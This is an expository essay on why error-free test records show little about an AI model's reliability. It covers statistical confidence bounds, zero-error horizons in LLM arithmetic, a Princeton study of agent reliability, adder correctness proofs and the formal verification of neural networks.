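When GPT-5.2 got 127 × 82 wrong, the GPUs running it almost certainly carried out billions of multiplications correctly. They would have done the same if its answer had been right. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, so the hardware's clean record is not evidence that the model's arithmetic is reliable.

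The error-free record covers the GPUs' multiplications of weights by other internal numbers. When a model is asked for 127 × 82, none of those multiplications is 127 × 82. The GPUs can do all of them correctly and the model can still give a wrong answer, just as a photocopier that never blurs a digit will reproduce any mistakes in an account book.

The same inference works for a pocket calculator because someone designed its circuits to compute the product the user asked for. If that design is correct, reliable circuits give reliable answers. For a language model, the inference would need the premise that the model's weights encode multiplication, and we can't establish that from the reliability of its hardware.

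Good hardware makes tests of a model more useful. Since silent faults are so rare, a model tested on one machine will behave almost the same way on another, apart from rounding differences.

### How much a clean test shows

Suppose a model answers *n* test questions without a mistake. The questions are independent random draws from the same distribution as those it will face in use. If its error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any error rate that would make the observed result less than 5% likely, so the highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

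(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

After 1,000 correct answers in a row, a system's error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about one mistake in 333 questions. Lowering that upper limit to one in a billion takes three billion tests without an error.

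A method with 95% confidence can mislead people up to 5% of the time. A model with an error rate of 0.3% will answer every question on a 1,000-question test correctly about one time in 20. If a company tests 20 such models and publishes only the best result, the published score has about a 64% chance of being perfect.

A perfect score on one test does not reliably predict a perfect score on another. Suppose every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the test. After *n* right answers, the chance that the next *m* are all right is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 1,000 right answers, the chance that the next 1,000 are all right is therefore 1,001/2,001, or about 50%.

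Someone with good reason to think the model might be flawless can draw a stronger conclusion from an error-free test, but the test rules out frequent errors much more easily than rare ones. Suppose the model is equally likely to be flawless or to err on 1% of questions. A model with a 1% error rate would answer 1,000 questions without a mistake only about once in 23,000 tries, so a model that does so is almost certainly flawless. If the alternative is instead a model that errs on one question in 100,000, that model would pass the same test 99% of the time, and a pass raises the probability of flawlessness only from 50% to 50.25%.

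The bound also depends on the test questions resembling the real ones. It limits the average error on one distribution, not the worst-case error. For example, the Neural GPU's clean record on random numbers did not reveal its failures on long carries. Intel estimated that the faulty Pentium made one error in nine billion random divisions. At that rate, a billion random tests would have had about an 89% chance of finding nothing, but Nicely came across the errors in his ordinary work.

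If a developer retrains a model to correct a mistake found in testing, the count of error-free tests has to restart from zero, because the retrained model may fail on problems it previously solved.

### Failure rates too low to test

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation regulators' target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one system, or 342 years for a thousand copies running at once.

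In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded in the early 1990s that statistical methods can't establish such rates even for ordinary software, because the standard methods require excessive testing. They also examined reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers find and fix bugs, and found that these require excessive testing too.

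Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that we can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic and argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. These positions are compatible because the difficulty depends on how much reliability must be shown. Showing that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is practical for many programs.

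A language model's arithmetic is much easier to test than flight software, because many copies can answer at once and an ordinary program can check the answers. At 1,000 answers a second, three billion tests would take 35 days. But there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of whole numbers with up to 20 digits, so a model with an error rate of one in a billion would still get about 10³¹ of them wrong.

### Why people trust an adder

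A record without errors can't show that an ordinary adding circuit is always right, either. Two 32-bit inputs can form 2⁶⁴ pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Three billion tests would cover about one pair in six billion, so they would almost certainly miss an error that affected only one pair. People trust the circuit because its design allows a short proof that it adds every pair correctly.

The simplest design has 32 identical columns. Column *i* takes one binary digit from each number, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, and a carry *c*ᵢ from the column to its right. It puts out a digit of the answer, *s*ᵢ, and a carry for the next column, *c*ᵢ₊₁. The three inputs have only eight combinations, so anyone can check that in every case

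*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ = 2*c*ᵢ₊₁ + *s*ᵢ.

For example, if all three inputs are 1, the column writes 1 and carries 1, and 3 = 2 + 1.

Now multiply each column's equation by its place value, 2ⁱ, and add up all 32 equations. The carry from one column to the next then appears on both sides with the same place value, so it cancels. The first carry is 0, which leaves

*A* + *B* = *S* + 2³² × (the last carry),

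where *A* and *B* are the two inputs and *S* is the 32-digit output. The circuit is therefore right for every pair of numbers, and the last carry shows when a sum is too large for 32 digits. Eight checks and a few lines of algebra replace 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tests.

Real chips compute carries in faster, more complicated ways, and engineers use formal verification to show that the results are the same.

*Design for Validation*, a NASA paper on life-critical systems by Johnson and Butler, says that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it. An adder suits it well because it repeats one small part. Standard training does nothing to arrange a language model's weights so that a proof is easy.

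### Thirty-five right answers out of 35

A perfect score can easily look like more evidence than it is. In an informal test, *LLM Mental Math*, the programmer Anand (2025) asked dozens of language models to multiply seven pairs of numbers, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, while Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10.

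The 35 tests covered only seven different products. Repeating a question shows whether a model's answer varies, not whether the model can multiply other numbers. With seven independent random tests and no errors, the models' error rates could still be as high as 35%, compared with 8.2% for 35 such tests. These figures use the exact formula because 3/*n* is a rough approximation for small *n*.

Even that figure assumes that Anand drew the seven products at random. Anand chose numbers with obvious patterns, such as 12,345 and 123,456,789. People have probably published the product of the last pair many times, so a model might have seen it in training. The three models' correct answers would still be hard to explain by luck. The check is therefore good evidence that they can do some long multiplications, but it can't show how rarely they fail.

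The check also had a software bug. In the first run, in May 2025, no model got credit for the hardest product, and OpenAI's reasoning models failed only on that one. The correct answer is 121,932,631,112,635,269. The check calculated the expected answer in JavaScript, which stores ordinary numbers in the 64-bit format. At this size, that format can hold only multiples of 16, and the nearest one ends in 264 instead of 269. The check could therefore have marked a correct answer wrong in 2025. Anand corrected the expected value in 2026 but did not retest the older models, so these results don't show how much models improved on that product.

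### Testing every problem up to a limit

Sato proposed a stricter measure in January 2026, the zero-error horizon. The tester fixes the model, the type of problem and the exact prompt, and always takes the highest-scoring token. Let *T*ₙ be the set of all problems up to size *n*, and *C* the set of problems the model answers correctly. The horizon is

max { *n* : *T*ₙ ⊆ *C* },

the largest size up to which the model answers every problem correctly. To find it, a program goes through all the problems from the smallest upwards and stops when the model makes a mistake.

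For multiplication, the size of a problem is the larger of its two numbers. GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 126, so it got all 15,876 products of numbers from 1 to 126 right, but it got 127 × 82 wrong. If that were the only mistake among the 16,129 products up to 127 × 127, a random test of 1,000 different products would have had about a 6% chance of including it.

| Task | Measure of size | GPT-5.2's horizon | A problem just beyond it |
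|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Larger number | 126 | 127 × 82, answered as 10,314 |
| Odd or even number of 1s | Length of the string | 4 | 11000, answered as odd |
| Balanced brackets | Length of the string | 10 | An unbalanced string, answered as balanced |
| Fewest colours for a network | Number of points | 4 | A network that needs two colours, answered as three |

The bracket problem was a run of opening brackets followed by a run of closing ones. A string one character beyond a horizon of 10 has 11 brackets, an odd number, so it cannot balance. Sato reports that the web version of GPT-5.2 often made the same mistake with written reasoning switched on. So an error found with one prompt can point to a more general weakness.

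A horizon can show differences between models that average accuracy doesn't. On all 9,801 products of numbers from 1 to 99, two models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, were both 98.6% accurate, with 140 and 141 errors. But the smaller model's first error came at 34 × 29, which gave it a horizon of 33, while the larger model's horizon was 42. The 3B version of Qwen was more accurate than the 1.5B version but had a lower horizon, 15 compared with 20.

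However, the comparison between the two large models depends on the prompt. Sato measured the horizon with five prompts that asked for the same product in different words. With four of them, the 72B model did better. With the other, "You are a calculator. Output only the result.", the 32B model reached 46 and the 72B model only 40. The 14B model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43. For uses where safety matters, Sato recommends measuring with several prompts and relying on the lowest result. That is sensible, but a sixth prompt could still give a lower result.

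A single mistake on a small problem can also sharply reduce the horizon, so the horizon is sensitive to rare errors but is a poor measure of overall skill. A model with a horizon of 9 might get half of its products wrong or only one in a million.

The larger Qwen models made more predictable errors. The share of wrong answers that missed the right one by a multiple of ten, up to 100, was 58% in the smallest model and 90% in the largest. Carries also hurt larger models more, relative to their performance on other problems. A tester who can't try every product can therefore look for failures by choosing problems with many carries.

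Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical. For multiplication, the number of problems grows with the square of the size of the numbers, so a horizon of one million would require a trillion tests. Sato made the search up to about ten times faster, mainly by sharing calculations between prompts that begin the same way, but this only about triples the range that can be tested. The shortcuts also changed the order of some operations, which altered less than 1% of the answers and none of the horizons.

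Sato notes that a model with a calculator may have an infinite horizon. No test can confirm this, because there are always larger numbers left to try. Confirming it would take an argument about how the system works, including how the model decides to use the calculator and what it does with the result.

### Repeating and rewording the same task

A tester can at least list the problems in arithmetic. Many companies want AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out tasks in several steps. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench.

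Each agent attempted each task five times, with random sampling switched off where the model allowed it. The researchers measured four aspects of reliability:

- Consistency includes whether an agent succeeds or fails every time it repeats a task. If its success rate on a task is *p*, its score for this is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five attempts give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04.
- Robustness is the accuracy that remains after a change, compared with the original accuracy. The changes included reworded instructions, different data formats and simulated failures of the tools.
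- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent that reports 90% confidence and then fails loses more than one that reports 60%.
- Safety is how rarely an agent breaks the rules of its task and how little harm it does when it breaks them. The researchers report it separately, because an average could hide rare but serious failures.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists agents with accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability scores, which average consistency, robustness and predictability, range only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent was not the most reliable, and its confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

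Reliability also improved more slowly than accuracy. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reports that in an early version of the study, reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the other. These exact ratios may no longer hold, because the researchers later corrected their consistency formula, which had scored every task with mixed results as 0. They also added newer models and found the same general trend. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

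The size of the gap partly reflects how the researchers built the scale. An agent with an accuracy of 17% can gain 83 percentage points, but one with a reliability of 0.69 can gain only 0.31. Many agents were already close to the maximum for robustness. Agents that fail every time also score well on consistency, and the least accurate agent had the fifth-highest score for consistent outcomes. The study is better evidence that accuracy and reliability are different than it is of the exact size of the gap.

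In *New Paper*, a post about their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their choice of measures is partly subjective and that unpredictable failures might stop mattering if agents became accurate enough. They think agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take 3,000 to 300,000 independent tasks without a failure, far more than the 191 in their study.

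A deeper problem with applying the rule to agents is that it assumes a fixed distribution of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent has none, because it may meet web pages, tools and requests that nobody anticipated. They also note that people disagree about whether an agent has failed when it gets the right result in an unsafe way. Sums don't raise that disagreement, but a model that handles invoices will still meet new wordings and layouts.

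### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification can cover a neural network's untested inputs, as it does for an adder. Many networks use a type of neuron called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For example, a tiny network might take two inputs, *x* and *y*, both between 0 and 1, and output *y* + ReLU(*x* − *y*). Someone might want to prove that this output never exceeds 1.

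A quick method is to follow the possible ranges. Since *x* − *y* is between −1 and 1, the neuron's output is between 0 and 1, and adding *y* gives something between 0 and 2. This is true but not precise enough. The verifier, the program that looks for a proof, then splits the problem into two cases:

- If *x* is at least as large as *y*, the neuron puts out *x* − *y*, so the network's output is *x*, which is at most 1.
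- If *x* is smaller, the neuron puts out 0, so the network's output is *y*, which is also at most 1.

These two cases cover infinitely many inputs. But each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons can produce as many as 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore use ranges to rule out as many cases as possible before splitting the rest.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used a method of this kind on experimental networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The researchers proved that several safety properties held across whole ranges of situations, and found a case where one network violated a desired property. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

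Most later work has dealt with image classifiers. A typical proof shows that a network will give a picture the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. It doesn't show that the label is right, because nobody has formally defined what counts as a picture of a cat, for example. Correctness is easier to specify in arithmetic, where a verifier can use the definition of multiplication.

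Transformers are harder to verify than simple ReLU networks, partly because they multiply internal values together. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy, not freedom from error, for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Their knowledge of how the networks worked let them write proofs much shorter than a check of every input, but the shorter proofs guaranteed a lower minimum accuracy.

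Rounding can make a valid proof useless for the real network. Suppose a network calculates (256 + *x*) − 256, and a verifier must prove that the result is positive for every *x* from 0.5 to 1. In exact arithmetic the result is *x*, so the proof is easy. But in BF16, 256 + *x* rounds to 256 for all these values, so the result is 0. The proof is correct, but only for a network that calculates without rounding. Bentley's proof of binary search failed for a similar reason.

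This has happened with real verifiers. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT exploited rounding errors to find altered images that changed a network's answer, although a verifier had ruled out such changes. A verifier can avoid the problem by allowing for every rounding step, but that makes the proof harder. For a language model, the proof would also have to cover every order in which the server might add the numbers.

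By 2026, verification software had proved limited properties of neural networks with millions of weights. One of the largest networks in the field's annual competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and the properties concern how it responds to small changes in individual pictures. There is no known proof that a large language model multiplies correctly. Such a model can have more than a thousand times as many weights as VGG-16, and the proof would have to cover a much wider range of inputs.

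### Evidence for trust over a stated range

A claim that a model is reliable can be tested only within stated limits. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, require a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence from those conditions. For a model that multiplies, the conditions include the exact model version, the prompt, the size and format of the numbers, and any tools the model uses. If one of these changes, the old evidence may no longer apply, and developers have to repeat the affected tests.

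A tester can check every case when the range of inputs is small. A shop with prices up to 999 yen and quantities up to 99 has 98,901 possible multiplications. If a model gets them all right with the shop's exact prompt, and the shop keeps the model's weights, settings and order of operations the same, only a hardware fault could produce a wrong answer later. But the program that marked the test calculated all the right answers, so the shop could use that program instead.

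A larger range requires a proof that combines small tested steps, as in the adder. Multiplying a long number by a single digit proceeds from right to left, and each step depends on the current digit, the multiplier and a carry from 0 to 8, which makes 10 × 10 × 9 = 900 cases. If a model gets all 900 right, and ordinary code sends each step as a separate request and passes on the carry, the argument for the adder covers numbers of any length. The argument would fail if the requests also contained earlier digits or other text, because nobody would have tested those prompts.

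Neither method works for questions that customers write in their own words. The best available evidence is a random sample of real questions, with the model's answers checked independently. If 3,000 answers contain no mistakes, a company can claim with 95% confidence that the model errs on fewer than one in 1,000 questions of that kind. The company needs a new sample whenever it changes the model or its customers start asking different questions.
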